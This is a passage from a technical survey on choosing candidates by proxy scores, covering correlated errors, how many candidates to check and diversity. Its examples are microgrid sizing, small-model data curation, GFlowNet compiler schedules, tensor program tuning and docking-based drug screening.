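where mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws (0.85 for k = 3 and 1.54 for k = 10). The gain from checking is proportional to √(1 − r). At r = 0.9 it is less than a third of what independent errors would allow.

Suppose the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates are checked, with ρ = 0.5. Their scores average 2.64, so their expected true value averages 1.32. If their residuals are independent, choosing the best of the ten adds 1.54 × 0.87 = 1.33, for a total of 2.65. If the residuals are correlated at r = 0.9, it adds only 0.42, for a total of 1.74. Both totals are slightly too low because they treat the ten scores as equal, when the higher scorers are more likely to turn out best. Correcting for this gives about 2.7 and 1.8. Using the top scorer unchecked gives 1.62.

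| Candidates checked, k | Expected true value of the best, r = 0 | Expected true value of the best, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 1.84 |

(Approximate values for the k highest scorers of 1,000 candidates at ρ = 0.5.)

Checking two candidates with independent errors is more useful than checking twenty whose errors are 90% correlated. With ten checks, that correlation also lowers the chance of finding a candidate in the true top 5% from about 99% to about 59%, which is not much better than the 49% for checking the top scorer alone.

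### How much proxy score a diverse set may give up

Reducing r usually means passing over some of the highest scorers. Let the top-k set have average score z₁ and residual correlation r₁, and let a diverse set of the same size have average score z₂ and residual correlation r₂. Treating the scores within each set as equal, the diverse set has the higher expected best value if

z₁ − z₂ < mₖ × (√(1 − ρ²) / ρ) × (√(1 − r₂) − √(1 − r₁)).

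The right-hand side is the largest drop in average proxy score, in standard deviations, that the designer can accept. The table gives some values for a top-k set with r₁ = 0.9.

| Proxy correlation ρ | Checks k | Affordable loss if r₂ = 0.5 | Affordable loss if r₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.04 | 1.82 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

When the proxy is weak, a designer can give up a lot of proxy score to get independent candidates. At ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the top ten average 2.64, but a fully independent set could average as little as 0.82 and still do as well. About a fifth of all candidates score higher than 0.82. At ρ = 0.9, the independent set must average at least 2.13, which only about one candidate in 60 exceeds. The more accurate the proxy, the closer the designer should stay to the top-scoring candidates. Checking more candidates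 also justifies giving up more proxy score, because mₖ grows with k.

The allowance is zero if r₂ = r₁. A set can look diverse and still have equally correlated errors, as the brackets sorted by number of screw holes do, and then any proxy score given up is a loss. Sorting the brackets by shape did help, since replacing A2 and A3 with B and C lowered the average simulated load by 2 kg but raised the best measured load by 29 kg.

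Designers who have already measured some candidates can estimate r before spending the new budget. They can subtract the proxy's prediction from each measured value, then check whether these errors are more similar between candidates that are close under the proposed distance than between candidates that are far apart. If they aren't, that distance measure is no use for picking a diverse set. This check requires old measurements of candidates similar to the new ones, which a search that has moved into a new region may not have.

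### Families that fail together

Errors often cluster, as they did for the three tubes, so assuming equal correlation between all pairs is convenient but often inaccurate. Suppose each family of designs has a 0.3 probability of having a flaw that the proxy misses, and a flawed family contains no acceptable candidate. If the designer checks candidates from only one family, they all fail with probability 0.3, however many there are. With one candidate from each of five independent families, they all fail only if all five families are flawed, which has probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024.

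Some flaws affect every family. If the steel supplied to the workshop is weaker than the simulation assumed, then tubes, trusses and plates all fall short. Let c be the probability of such a common flaw and f the probability that a family has a flaw of its own. With one check in each of a families, the probability that all fail is

c + (1 − c) × fᵃ.

The second term shrinks quickly as *a* grows, but the first does not change. In the table, each family still fails with probability 0.3 overall, but in the last column 0.05 of that comes from a shared flaw.

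| Families checked | All fail, no common flaw | All fail, common flaw with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.050 |

Even if a flaw common to all the families is fairly unlikely, it soon becomes the main remaining risk as more families are checked. Going from one family to three removes most of the risk that diversity can remove, and going from five to ten removes practically nothing. Instead of adding more families at that stage, the designer would do better to look for whatever they all have in common, such as an input to the simulation. The checks can still expose a common flaw, because it makes every candidate perform worse than predicted.

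A designer with ten checks also has to decide how to divide them among families. Suppose that a family has a 0.3 probability of being flawed, in which case all its members fail, and that each member of a sound family independently fails with probability 0.5. With b checks in each of a families, the probability that all the checks fail is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ᵇ)ᵃ. This is 30% for ten checks in one family, 10% for five in each of two, 2.4% for two in each of five, and 1.3% for one in each of ten. If the families are equally promising, spreading the checks as widely as possible is always best. But they seldom are, and the tenth family on a ranked list may well be worse than the first, so two or three checks in each of a few families may do nearly as well.

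### Choosing k

The value of each additional check falls quickly. In the example with independent errors, the second check adds 0.42 standard deviations of true value, the fifth adds 0.09, and the eleventh to twentieth together add 0.17. If each check costs the equivalent of 0.02 standard deviations of true value, the designer should stop after 13. With residuals correlated at 0.9 and the same cost per check, the designer should stop after four. Shared errors make checking less useful, so fewer checks are worth paying for. A designer who knows the candidates are all alike should therefore check a few and spend the rest of the money on finding different ones.

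In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, Dahan and Mendelson (2001) study this trade-off in product development, where a company tests several designs in parallel and launches the most profitable. They find closed-form solutions when profits follow one of the extreme-value distributions, which describe the maximum of many draws. If profits follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, with scale β, the best of k designs earns on average β × ln k more than a single design. The k-th test adds about β/k, so another test is worth running until its added profit falls to the cost c of a test, which gives k = β/c. With β = $50,000 and tests at $5,000 each, the company should run ten.

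Total spending is kc = β, whatever a test costs. If the price of a test halves, the company should run twice as many and spend the same amount. This is exactly true only in the Gumbel case. When very large profits are more common, each additional test has a better chance of finding one, and cheaper tests justify a larger total budget. When profits have an upper limit, the company should spend less in total as tests get cheaper.

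When checks are imprecise, the designer can spend money on making each one more accurate as well as on checking more candidates. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, consider companies that test new ideas on random groups of users and have a limited number of users to divide among the tests. The best strategy depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes. If they come from rare successes, it makes sense to test many ideas, each on a small sample of users, because a small sample is enough to detect a very large success.

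Noise in the checks also strengthens the case for diversity. Suppose each check has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale as before. For ten candidates at ρ = 0.5 with independent residuals, the gain from choosing the best drops by about 6%, from 1.33 to 1.26. If the residuals are correlated at 0.9, it drops by a third, from 0.42 to 0.28, because near-copies differ so little in true value that even fairly precise checks often rank the wrong one first.

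All of this assumes that the designer fixes k in advance and runs the checks together. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001) compare this with testing one design after another in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*. Parallel tests finish sooner, but a designer who tests in sequence can learn from each result and usually needs fewer tests. The best plan may mix the two, depending on what a test costs, how long it takes and how much the designer already knows. Loch and colleagues also find that parallel testing becomes less attractive when tests are noisy or are run under simulated conditions.

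Learning from each check before choosing the next is especially valuable when candidates share errors. In the model with five independent families, a designer who checks one family at a time and stops at the first acceptable candidate needs 1.4 checks on average, instead of five, and has the same 0.24% chance of finding nothing. In the bracket example, the first broken tube would have been reason enough to skip the other two. Sequential checking therefore makes up for some lack of diversity in the original list, as long as the list includes a different kind of candidate to try next. When a check takes weeks and all k can run at once, waiting for each result may be worse than running the extra checks.

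### Sizing a microgrid

*BOOST* (Chehade and Karaki, 2025) applies ordinal optimization to choosing the sizes of the solar panels and battery in a microgrid, a small local electricity system. The microgrid also has a diesel generator and a connection to the main grid. The proxy is a simple model of a year's operation in which the generator can run at any level up to its maximum. The more accurate model also requires a running generator to produce at least a minimum amount. This adds on-off decisions that make the optimization problem harder, and each design takes about three times as long to evaluate.

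From a grid of 100 combinations of sizes, they screened 90 with the simple model and checked the 18 cheapest with the accurate one. They chose the number of checks using the formula for blind picking, which is cautious because it assumes the simple model is no better than chance. Under that assumption, 18 designs picked from 90 would include one of the best nine with probability 0.88. On their synthetic test data, the procedure found the same design as an exhaustive search with the accurate model, at 13.169 cents per kilowatt-hour. It took 82 seconds instead of 170, or 51.8% less time.

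The result is weak evidence about the value of checking, because the proxy was almost perfect. The two models' rankings of the 100 designs had a correlation of 1.000 to three decimals. Screening all 100 with the simple model alone took 53 seconds and would have led to a design about as good. A handful of checks would have confirmed this, so most of the 18 were unnecessary. The accurate model is also only a stand-in for the real target. Both models use the same year of hourly demand, sunshine and prices, and if that year is unrepresentative, both give wrong cost estimates for every design. In the family model, this is a common flaw, and no choice among the 90 designs protects against it.

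### Choosing training data with small models

Developers of language models use a much less reliable proxy when they choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train small models on each and compare those. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested how well this works on 23 data recipes, which are ways of selecting, filtering and mixing text. For the target, they trained larger models, with up to a billion parameters, on each recipe and tuned the training settings separately each time, as a developer would. The study took more than 20,000 training runs.

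They report the regret from checking only the top k recipes, which is the gap in performance between the best recipe overall and the best of the k that ranked highest with the small models. Every recipe's performance is measured on the tuned larger model. When the small models used a standard learning rate (the size of the steps a model takes as it learns), their ranking had a correlation below 0.75 with the true one. For small k, the regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss (the model's average prediction error on text held out from training), which is a large penalty.

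The errors come partly from using one learning rate for every recipe. A public dataset called DCLM did better than a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one common learning rate, and worse at a slightly higher one. A single training step shows why this can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes validation loss by approximately

−η × A + ½η² × B,

where A measures how well the training data push the model in the direction that the validation text rewards, and B measures the effect of curvature. Suppose that one dataset has A = 2 and B = 30, and another has A = 1.8 and B = 10. At η = 0.01 the first lowers the loss more, by 0.0185 against 0.0175. At η = 0.05 the second does, by 0.0775 against 0.0625. An unsuitable learning rate is likely to penalise similar recipes in similar ways, which would make it a shared error. The 23 recipes fall into four groups (domain mixtures,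 existing datasets, quality filters and degrees of deduplication), so a team could easily have drawn up a varied shortlist. Wang and colleagues instead took the top k by proxy score, so their regret figures apply to that rule only.

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to improve the proxy. If the small models train with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, the first term dominates and the ranking depends mostly on A. They argue that A reflects how closely the training data resemble the validation text, and that this changes little with model size. They prove a version of the claim for a simplified network with random features. In their experiments, the rank correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models, and the regret came close to zero even when k was small. They did not test models above a billion parameters or training with more than one pass through the data.

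In the normal model with independent errors, if a proxy has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true target, the top-ranked of 23 candidates has an expected true value about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a rank correlation of 0.75, a team can reach the same expected value by checking the top three and keeping the best. Improving the proxy by lowering the learning rate takes almost no work, while each check requires training and tuning a large model, so here a team should try improving the proxy first.

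## Compiler schedules sampled from a simplified hardware model

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. If several processors share the work, it must also produce a schedule, a plan of which processor performs each operation and in what order. Zhang and colleagues sampled schedules that looked fast on a simplified model of the hardware, ran 100 of them through a more detailed model, and kept the fastest. They compared this method with three more conventional ways of finding schedules.

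### What the proxy computes and what it omits

The compiler starts with a list of operations and, for each one, the other operations whose results it needs. In the experiments, four identical devices share the work, and each performs one operation at a time. A good schedule has a short makespan, which is the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large job.

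Before scheduling, engineers time each operation on the hardware. Let dᵢ be the duration of operation i. The proxy starts every operation as early as it can, at time

tᵢ = max (tₖ + dₖ),

where k runs over all the operations that i must wait for, either because i needs their results or because they come earlier on the same device. An operation that waits for nothing starts at time zero. The latest finishing time is the makespan M(x), and the proxy score is the speedup over a single device,

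U(x) = Σ dᵢ / M(x),

which cannot exceed 4 with four devices.

Suppose operation 1 takes 2 milliseconds. Operations 2 and 3 take 3 milliseconds each and need the result of operation 1. Operation 4 takes 2 milliseconds and needs the results of operations 2 and 3. A single device needs 10 milliseconds for all four. If a second device runs operation 3 while the first runs operation 2, the makespan falls to 7 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.43.

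The proxy assumes that the recorded durations are exact and that data moves between devices instantly. If each transfer in the example takes 2 milliseconds, operation 3 can't start until time 4, its result reaches the first device at time 9, and the job ends at 11. The schedule the proxy ranks best is then slower than using one device. The error is shared, because the proxy underestimates the running time of every schedule that sends a lot of data between devices. The search also tends to select these schedules, since spreading the work over more devices usually shortens the proxy's makespan but increases transfer time.

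### How a GFlowNet builds a schedule

To get a varied batch, Zhang and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) contrasts this with methods that return a single optimum. A GFlowNet produces good solutions more often but can still produce worse ones. Researchers first used GFlowNets to generate small molecules, and the next section covers the objection that they diversify too much in that use.

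The model starts with an empty schedule. Each action picks an operation whose predecessors are already in the schedule and puts it next in line on one of the devices. Because of this rule, the devices can carry out every finished schedule.

The same schedule can be built in several ways, since two operations on different devices can often be added to the plan in either order. A sampler that ignored this would oversample schedules that can be built in many orders. The GFlowNet corrects for this by treating reward as a fluid that enters at the empty plan, divides at every choice, and reaches each finished schedule x in an amount equal to its reward R(x). The total flow Z is the sum of all the rewards. At every partial plan, the flow in equals the flow out. *Discrete Flow-Based Generative Models for Measurement Optimization in Quantum Computing* (2025) gives this condition as the basis of the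 training. The probability of an action is its share of the flow that leaves the current plan.

Suppose the first action leads to partial plan a or b. Plan a can lead to schedule 1 or 2, and plan b can lead to schedule 2 or 3. The rewards for schedules 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 2 and 2, so the total Z is 10. If the two routes to schedule 2 share its reward equally, the flow through a is 7, with 6 going to schedule 1 and 1 to schedule 2. The flow through b is 3, with 1 going to schedule 2 and 2 to schedule 3.

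| Route | Flow | Probability of the route, f | Z × f | R(x) × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → a → schedule 1 | 6 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 | 6 | 6 × 1 |
| start → a → schedule 2 | 1 | 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 | 1 | 2 × 1/2 |
| start → b → schedule 2 | 1 | 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 | 1 | 2 × 1/2 |
| start → b → schedule 3 | 2 | 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 | 2 | 2 × 1 |

The sampler produces the three schedules with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, in proportion to their rewards. A sampler that weighted each action by the total reward reachable through it would choose action a with probability 8/12 and produce schedule 2 a third of the time.

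The last two columns illustrate trajectory balance, the condition that most GFlowNet training tries to satisfy. For every route from the empty plan to a finished schedule x,

Z × f = R(x) × b.

Here f is the product of the action probabilities along the route, and b, the backward probability, is the chance of retracing that route when undoing the schedule one step at a time. The backward probabilities of all the routes to x add up to one, so adding the equation over those routes gives Z × (probability of x) = R(x), which is the proportionality the model is supposed to achieve.

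A real job has too many routes to list, so the model learns from samples. It usually has no collection of good schedules to imitate, so it draws routes from its own current policy, sometimes with random actions mixed in, as *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (2026) describes. For each route, it computes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides and adjusts its probabilities to reduce this difference. If the model in the example reached schedule 1 with probability 0.3, the left side would be 3 and the right side 6, so the adjustment would make that route more likely.

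Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older way to sample in proportion to a reward, changes one solution a little at a time and may take very long to move from one good region to another. A trained GFlowNet builds every sample from scratch, so it can reach either region directly, as *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) points out.

### One model for many jobs

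Compilers constantly have to schedule new jobs, and training a new model for each would cancel the time saved by using a fast proxy. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the model the job's graph of operations as an input. Training one model for all jobs is difficult because Z differs enormously between them. A second network could predict log Z for each job, but a bad prediction can push the training in the wrong direction.

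Suppose the model makes a route too likely, so that log f is 1 too high. If the predicted log Z is 3 too low, the left side of the balance equation comes out 2 too low instead of 1 too high, so the adjustment makes the route even more likely. Errors of this size are hard to avoid when log Z is in the tens for some jobs and in the thousands for others.

Their solution removes the prediction. Rearranging the balance equation gives an estimate of log Z from any single route,

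ζ = log R(x) + log b − log f.

When the model is correct, all routes for the same job give the same ζ. Training therefore reduces the variance of ζ across a batch of 100 routes for one job. On real jobs, the schedules improved much earlier in training with this loss than with a network that predicted log Z, and the final schedules ran faster.

### Temperature

The reward also determines how strongly the sampler prefers high proxy scores. With four devices, Zhang and colleagues set

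log R(x) = (U(x) − 4) / τ,

where τ is the temperature (they write it as σ). If two schedules differ in speedup by Δ, the faster one is e^(Δ/τ) times as likely to come up.

| Temperature τ | Advantage of a speedup 0.01 higher | Advantage of a speedup 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times as likely | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.01 | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
| 0.005 | 7.4 times | 485 million times |

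The temperature has to be low because bad schedules vastly outnumber good ones. Suppose a job has a million schedules with a speedup of 2 for every one with a speedup of 3. If the reward were the speedup itself, fewer than two draws in a million would give one of the faster schedules. At τ = 0.1, about 2% of draws would, and at τ = 0.05, nearly all would. When Zhang and colleagues used the speedup as the reward, finding good schedules took a prohibitive number of samples.

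A low temperature works like a narrow margin m with a gradual cutoff, and as it approaches zero the sampler approaches an ordinary optimizer. Training at a single low temperature was unreliable. A model trained only at 0.01 found worse schedules than one trained only at 0.03. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one model on temperatures drawn at random between 0.01 and 1, with the temperature given as an input. At 0.01, this model found better schedules than either single-temperature model, and it also worked at 0.005, below its training range. Users can therefore adjust the balance between variety and proxy score without training a new model.

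The reward does not favour schedules that differ from one another. The batch varies because many different schedules have nearly equal scores, and a large family of similar schedules takes up most of it. If 99% of the near-optimal schedules send too much data between devices, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one that doesn't, and a random sample of ten has less than a 10% chance. A rule that spaces candidates apart, like the one in step 3 of the procedure, could find one of these rare schedules with fewer checks if it measured distance by data transfer.

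A trained model also only approximates the intended probabilities. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a GFlowNet on a test problem with two separate regions of high reward, and its samples concentrated in one of them. They propose training a second GFlowNet to find high-reward objects that the first samples too rarely. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls GFlowNets "notoriously difficult to train" and reports that such exploration methods can take up to four times as long per sample. If the sampler misses a region, the batch will contain no schedules from it, and the scores of the schedules it does find won't show that any are missing.

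### The experiment

The main test used one real job with about 78 operations. The GFlowNet generated 1,000 schedules at a temperature of 0.005, and the 100 with the best proxy scores went on to the target. Three other methods supplied candidates for comparison:

- List scheduling is a hand-written rule that gives priority to operations on the chain that limits the total time. It produces one schedule.
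- A genetic algorithm recombines good schedules over many generations. It supplied the best 100 of its final population.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy to earn a high average reward. It builds schedules by the same actions as the GFlowNet, with a bonus for continuing to explore, and also supplied the best 100 of 1,000.

Three altered models of the hardware served as targets. In the noisy-runtime target, the recorded durations are wrong. The other two add a transfer delay of a × (amount of data) + b. The first term dominates in the bandwidth-limited target, and the fixed delay b dominates in the latency-limited one. Schedules that scored well on the proxy differed by up to a factor of two in target speedup, so checking several of them on the target could find a faster one.

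The table gives the speedups with their spread over repeated runs. List scheduling has no spread because it produces the same schedule every time. The last column gives the average graph-edit distance between candidates, which measures how differently they order operations on the devices.

| Method | Proxy | Noisy runtimes | Bandwidth-limited | Latency-limited | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
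| List scheduling | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 ± 0.00 | 2.86 ± 0.15 | 1.29 ± 0.45 | 1.80 ± 0.34 | 56 |
| PPO | 3.28 ± 0.07 | 3.07 ± 0.09 | 1.38 ± 0.49 | 1.87 ± 0.38 | 85 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 ± 0.02 | 3.05 ± 0.04 | 1.78 ± 0.03 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 95 |

The four methods score almost the same on the proxy. But when transfers are slow, list scheduling's single schedule is barely faster than using one device, while the GFlowNet's best schedule is 1.78 times as fast as one device. The GFlowNet's proxy speedup was only 0.07 lower than PPO's, so the loss from its variety was small in terms of the break-even condition derived earlier.

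With noisy runtimes, PPO does as well as the GFlowNet, probably because wrong durations produce errors that are closer to independent across schedules. A mistimed operation affects some schedules more than others, depending on what else has to wait for it. Since the high-scoring schedules have no obvious fault in common, almost any batch of them will do.

The spreads are more informative than the averages. PPO's bandwidth-limited result varies by 0.49 between runs, so some of its runs do as well as the GFlowNet while others do far worse. Such a large spread would be nearly impossible if the 100 schedules in a run had independent errors. If the spreads are standard deviations and the errors are roughly normal, the best of 100 independent draws varies only 0.43 times as much as a single draw. Single schedules would then need a standard deviation of about 1.14, and the best of 100 would be about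 2.9 above the average schedule. PPO's best averaged 1.38, so its average schedule would need a speedup of about −1.5, but a speedup can't be negative. The schedules within a run must therefore succeed or fail largely together, as they would if they shared an error. This suggests that someone with only PPO could benefit from training it several times and dividing the 100 checks among the runs, though the study did not test this.

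Zhang and colleagues then trained the models on eight real jobs and tested them on four others, with between a dozen and 128 operations.

| Method | Proxy, best | Proxy, average of 100 | Noisy runtimes | Bandwidth-limited | Latency-limited | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.51 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.59 ± 0.18 | 2.58 ± 0.18 | 2.46 ± 0.16 | 1.55 ± 0.17 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 52 |
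| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.20 | 2.23 ± 0.27 | 2.28 ± 0.26 | 0.91 ± 0.20 | 1.43 ± 0.10 | 53 |
| GFlowNet | 2.71 ± 0.03 | 2.66 ± 0.01 | 2.71 ± 0.01 | 1.73 ± 0.01 | 1.95 ± 0.03 | 88 |

The GFlowNet did best on all three targets, though its lead over the genetic algorithm was modest when transfers were slow. PPO, which kept its earlier settings, did not converge in this experiment. Its 100 checked schedules did about as well as the single schedule from list scheduling on two targets and worse on the third.

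A further test on 50 synthetic jobs gives only proxy scores and diversity. The best schedules from each of the four methods had an average speedup between 3.44 and 3.48, and the GFlowNet again had the most varied batch. The test shows that the model can handle unfamiliar jobs, but it doesn't measure how fast they would run on a different target.

### Whether diversity explains the result

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a varied batch of good schedules protects against errors in the proxy. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effects of the other differences between the methods.

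List scheduling had one candidate and the other methods had 100, which gave them an advantage even without much variety. A fairer comparison would have included 100 versions of list scheduling, made for instance by randomly perturbing its priorities.

That leaves three methods with batches of equal size. On the first job, ranking them by edit distance gives the same order as ranking them by speedup on either the bandwidth-limited or the latency-limited target. The rankings would match by chance one time in six, and the two targets are too similar to count as separate confirmations.

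More varied batches did not always do better on the real jobs. PPO's batches were more varied than the genetic algorithm's on all three of the study's distance measures, yet did worse on every target. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PPO's low proxy scores, and note that if variety were enough, choosing schedules at random would work. But low proxy scores can't be the whole explanation, since list scheduling had the best proxy score and the worst bandwidth-limited result.

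The distance measures may be part of the problem. One compares the operations' start times, and by that measure PPO's batches on the real jobs were the most varied, at 43 against 27 for the GFlowNet. Another also compares the device each operation runs on. The four devices are identical, so relabelling them turns one schedule into as many as 24 that this measure counts as different, although all should take the same time. None of the measures includes how much data a schedule moves, which is what the proxy gets wrong on two of the three targets. PPO's edit distance of 85 on the first job was close to the GFlowNet's 95, even though PPO's schedules evidently shared an error.

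A direct test would keep the method fixed and change only the choice of candidates. For example, one could check the 100 samples with the best scores among PPO's 1,000, and then 100 chosen to differ from one another. The same comparison within the GFlowNet's samples would show whether its advantage depends on variety. The study includes neither comparison. It also does not report how the results change with k, which a user who can run only ten checks would need to know.

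All three targets are simulations, and they differ from the proxy in ways that its designers had already listed. Someone who knows that transfers are slow can add the delay formula to the proxy and search again. On a real machine, some errors would come from causes that nobody had thought to model, and the experiment does not show whether the GFlowNet's schedules would differ in the ways that matter for those errors.

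### Evidence from real processors

No published study appears to have run a GFlowNet's schedules on a physical device. The closest evidence comes from a related problem, in which a compiler searches for a fast way to carry out one heavy calculation, such as a neural network layer. Different loop orders and block sizes can produce identical results at very different speeds. Compiler researchers routinely rank the options with a lightweight model and measure only a few. *Pruner* (2024) uses a hardware formula to select a small set of options for later verification. *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) uses a learned model's scores to guide the choice of programs, but not to replace measured run times.

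Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, ran the comparison that the schedule study lacks, on a real graphics processor. Their system, AutoTVM, searches for programs that a learned cost model predicts to be fast. It then picks a batch S from the top of that pool by maximising

−Σ (predicted cost of each program in S) + α × Σ (number of different values of each setting in S).

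The second term rewards a batch for covering many block sizes, loop orders and so on, so a second program with the same settings adds nothing to it. Setting α to zero selects the programs predicted to run fastest, so the test changes only the selection rule. For most of the calculations Chen and colleagues tried, the diverse batch made no difference, and for one it led to faster programs. They kept the rule because it did no harm and took almost no time.

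This weakens the case for diversity, but the conditions differ from those in the schedule study. AutoTVM retrains its cost model on each measured batch before picking the next, which makes up for some lack of diversity. Each measurement also takes only a few seconds, so a wasted batch loses little time. The number of different settings may also poorly predict which programs the cost model misjudges.

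*Chameleon* (Ahn, Pilligundla and colleagues, 2020) got a larger effect from a different rule. The candidates formed clusters, and many programs within a cluster ran at similar speeds, so the system measures only the program at the centre of each cluster. Adding this rule to AutoTVM's search reduced tuning time for three neural networks by 71% to 77%, and the resulting networks ran 3% to 5% faster. In a direct comparison with AutoTVM's diversity rule, the clustering rule improved results by 13.5% on average, or 19.0% with a search based on reinforcement learning.

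The clustering rule does not isolate the effect of diversity either. When it picks an already measured program, the system substitutes a new one that combines the most common settings among the candidates, and some of the gain may come from these new programs. Still, programs in the same cluster ran at similar speeds, which supports the view that measuring near-copies is wasteful. The main saving was in the number of measurements, which fell by about half.

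A distance measure can also use engineers' knowledge of the hardware. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes EquiForge, which treats two programs as the same if they differ only in details unlikely to affect speed. For example, it merges AB + AC with AC + AB but keeps A(B + C) separate because it needs one matrix multiplication instead of two. EquiForge ranks the remaining programs by an optimistic estimate of run time, then measures a shortlist in rounds, measuring the faster ones more often.

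One result from Zhan and colleagues shows why structurally different candidates are worth keeping. A rival system favors programs that launch fewer separate routines on the processor, and for one calculation it chose a single routine that repeated part of the work for every block of output. EquiForge found a program with two routines that stored the intermediate results, and this ran 1.28 times as fast as the single-routine version in the same search. A shortlist of only single-routine programs would have missed it. Across 21 test cases on two types of graphics processor, EquiForge's programs were on average 1.32 times as fast as the best competing ones. Merging near-copies early also made the search much quicker. In one case, EquiForge found 330 distinct programs in 17 seconds, while a version that merged near-copies only at the end had found 72 when it timed out after two hours. Zhan and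 colleagues did not test whether a less varied shortlist would have led to slower final programs.

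## Molecules and proteins chosen by computed scores and tested in the laboratory

Drug chemists routinely use a computed proxy, usually a docking score, to choose which molecules to make and test. To compute the score, a program fits a model of each molecule into a pocket of a protein in thousands of positions and estimates how strongly the molecule would bind there. Chemists then have a few dozen of the best-scoring molecules made and test them in an assay, a laboratory measurement of binding or some other effect. A molecule that shows activity is a hit, and the hit rate is the fraction of tested molecules that are hits.

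### A chain of proxies

An assay checks the docking score, but the assay is also a proxy. A molecule that blocks an enzyme in a test tube may do nothing in a living cell, and one that works in mice may not help patients. Docking billions of molecules is slow, so some searches add another proxy before docking, a trained model that predicts docking scores faster.

Jain, Raparthy and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective GFlowNets*, give two reasons for sending varied candidates down this chain. First, a learned predictor makes errors on unfamiliar molecules, and different kinds of molecules are less likely to share those errors. Second, molecules with the same result in even a perfectly precise assay can differ in how well they work in the body, so carrying several forward makes it more likely that one succeeds. Jain and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and benchmark tasks, so they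 have no evidence from patients.

The normal model used earlier gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that docking scores correlate at 0.5 with assay results, assay results correlate at 0.5 with benefit to patients, and the errors at the two steps are independent. Docking scores then correlate at only 0.25 with benefit. If chemists assay the top ten of 1,000 molecules and develop the best one, its expected assay result is 2.68 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected benefit is only 1.34 standard deviations above. If they instead take the best three to a later test that measures benefit itself, and the assay's errors on those three are independent, the best of them has an expected benefit of about 1.9. If the errors are correlated at 0.9, that figure falls to about 1.4, so developing the two extra molecules adds little.

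Assays also have known faults that chemists can check for. Some molecules clump together in solution and disable almost any enzyme, so they pass an inhibition assay without fitting the pocket. Careful groups add detergent to break up the clumps and test each hit against unrelated enzymes.

### Hit rates down the ranking

Chemists usually test only the top of a docking list, so they learn little about how hit rate changes with score. A 2019 campaign on the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein that responds to dopamine in the brain, was an exception. The chemists docked 138 million molecules, nearly all of which had not yet been made but could be ordered from a supplier. They ordered 589 from high, middle and low ranks, and the supplier made 549. Of these, 122 were hits, meaning that at a concentration of 10 micromolar they displaced more than half of a radioactive marker from the receptor.

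Docking scores are estimated energies, so lower is better. The hit rate was between 22% and 26% for scores of about −65 kilocalories per mole or lower. It fell steadily as scores worsened, to 12% at −54 and zero at −43. The proxy was therefore informative over a wide range, although about three quarters of even the best-scoring molecules failed.

The chemists estimated from this curve that the library held about 453,000 molecules that bind the receptor, with a 95% range of 188,000 to 1,035,000. Those molecules belong to more than 72,000 scaffolds, the frameworks of rings and connecting chains left when the side groups are removed. Good candidates were plentiful, so the search was limited by how many the chemists could test.

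Within the flat stretch at the top of the curve, a chemist could choose a worse-scoring molecule for the sake of diversity without reducing the expected number of hits. The break-even condition derived earlier would have been too strict here because it assumes that true value falls with every step down the ranking.

The campaign also compared two ways of choosing molecules from the top of the list. Chemists looked at the docked structures and picked 124 molecules that seemed to interact with the receptor in favourable and varied ways. Another 114 were chosen from the same ranks by score alone. About 24% of each group were hits. Among the hits, 44% of those picked by eye bound at concentrations below one micromolar, against 27% of those picked by score, and the chemists' picks included the campaign's most potent molecule. But with only about 30 hits in each group, the difference in potency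 could easily be due to chance.

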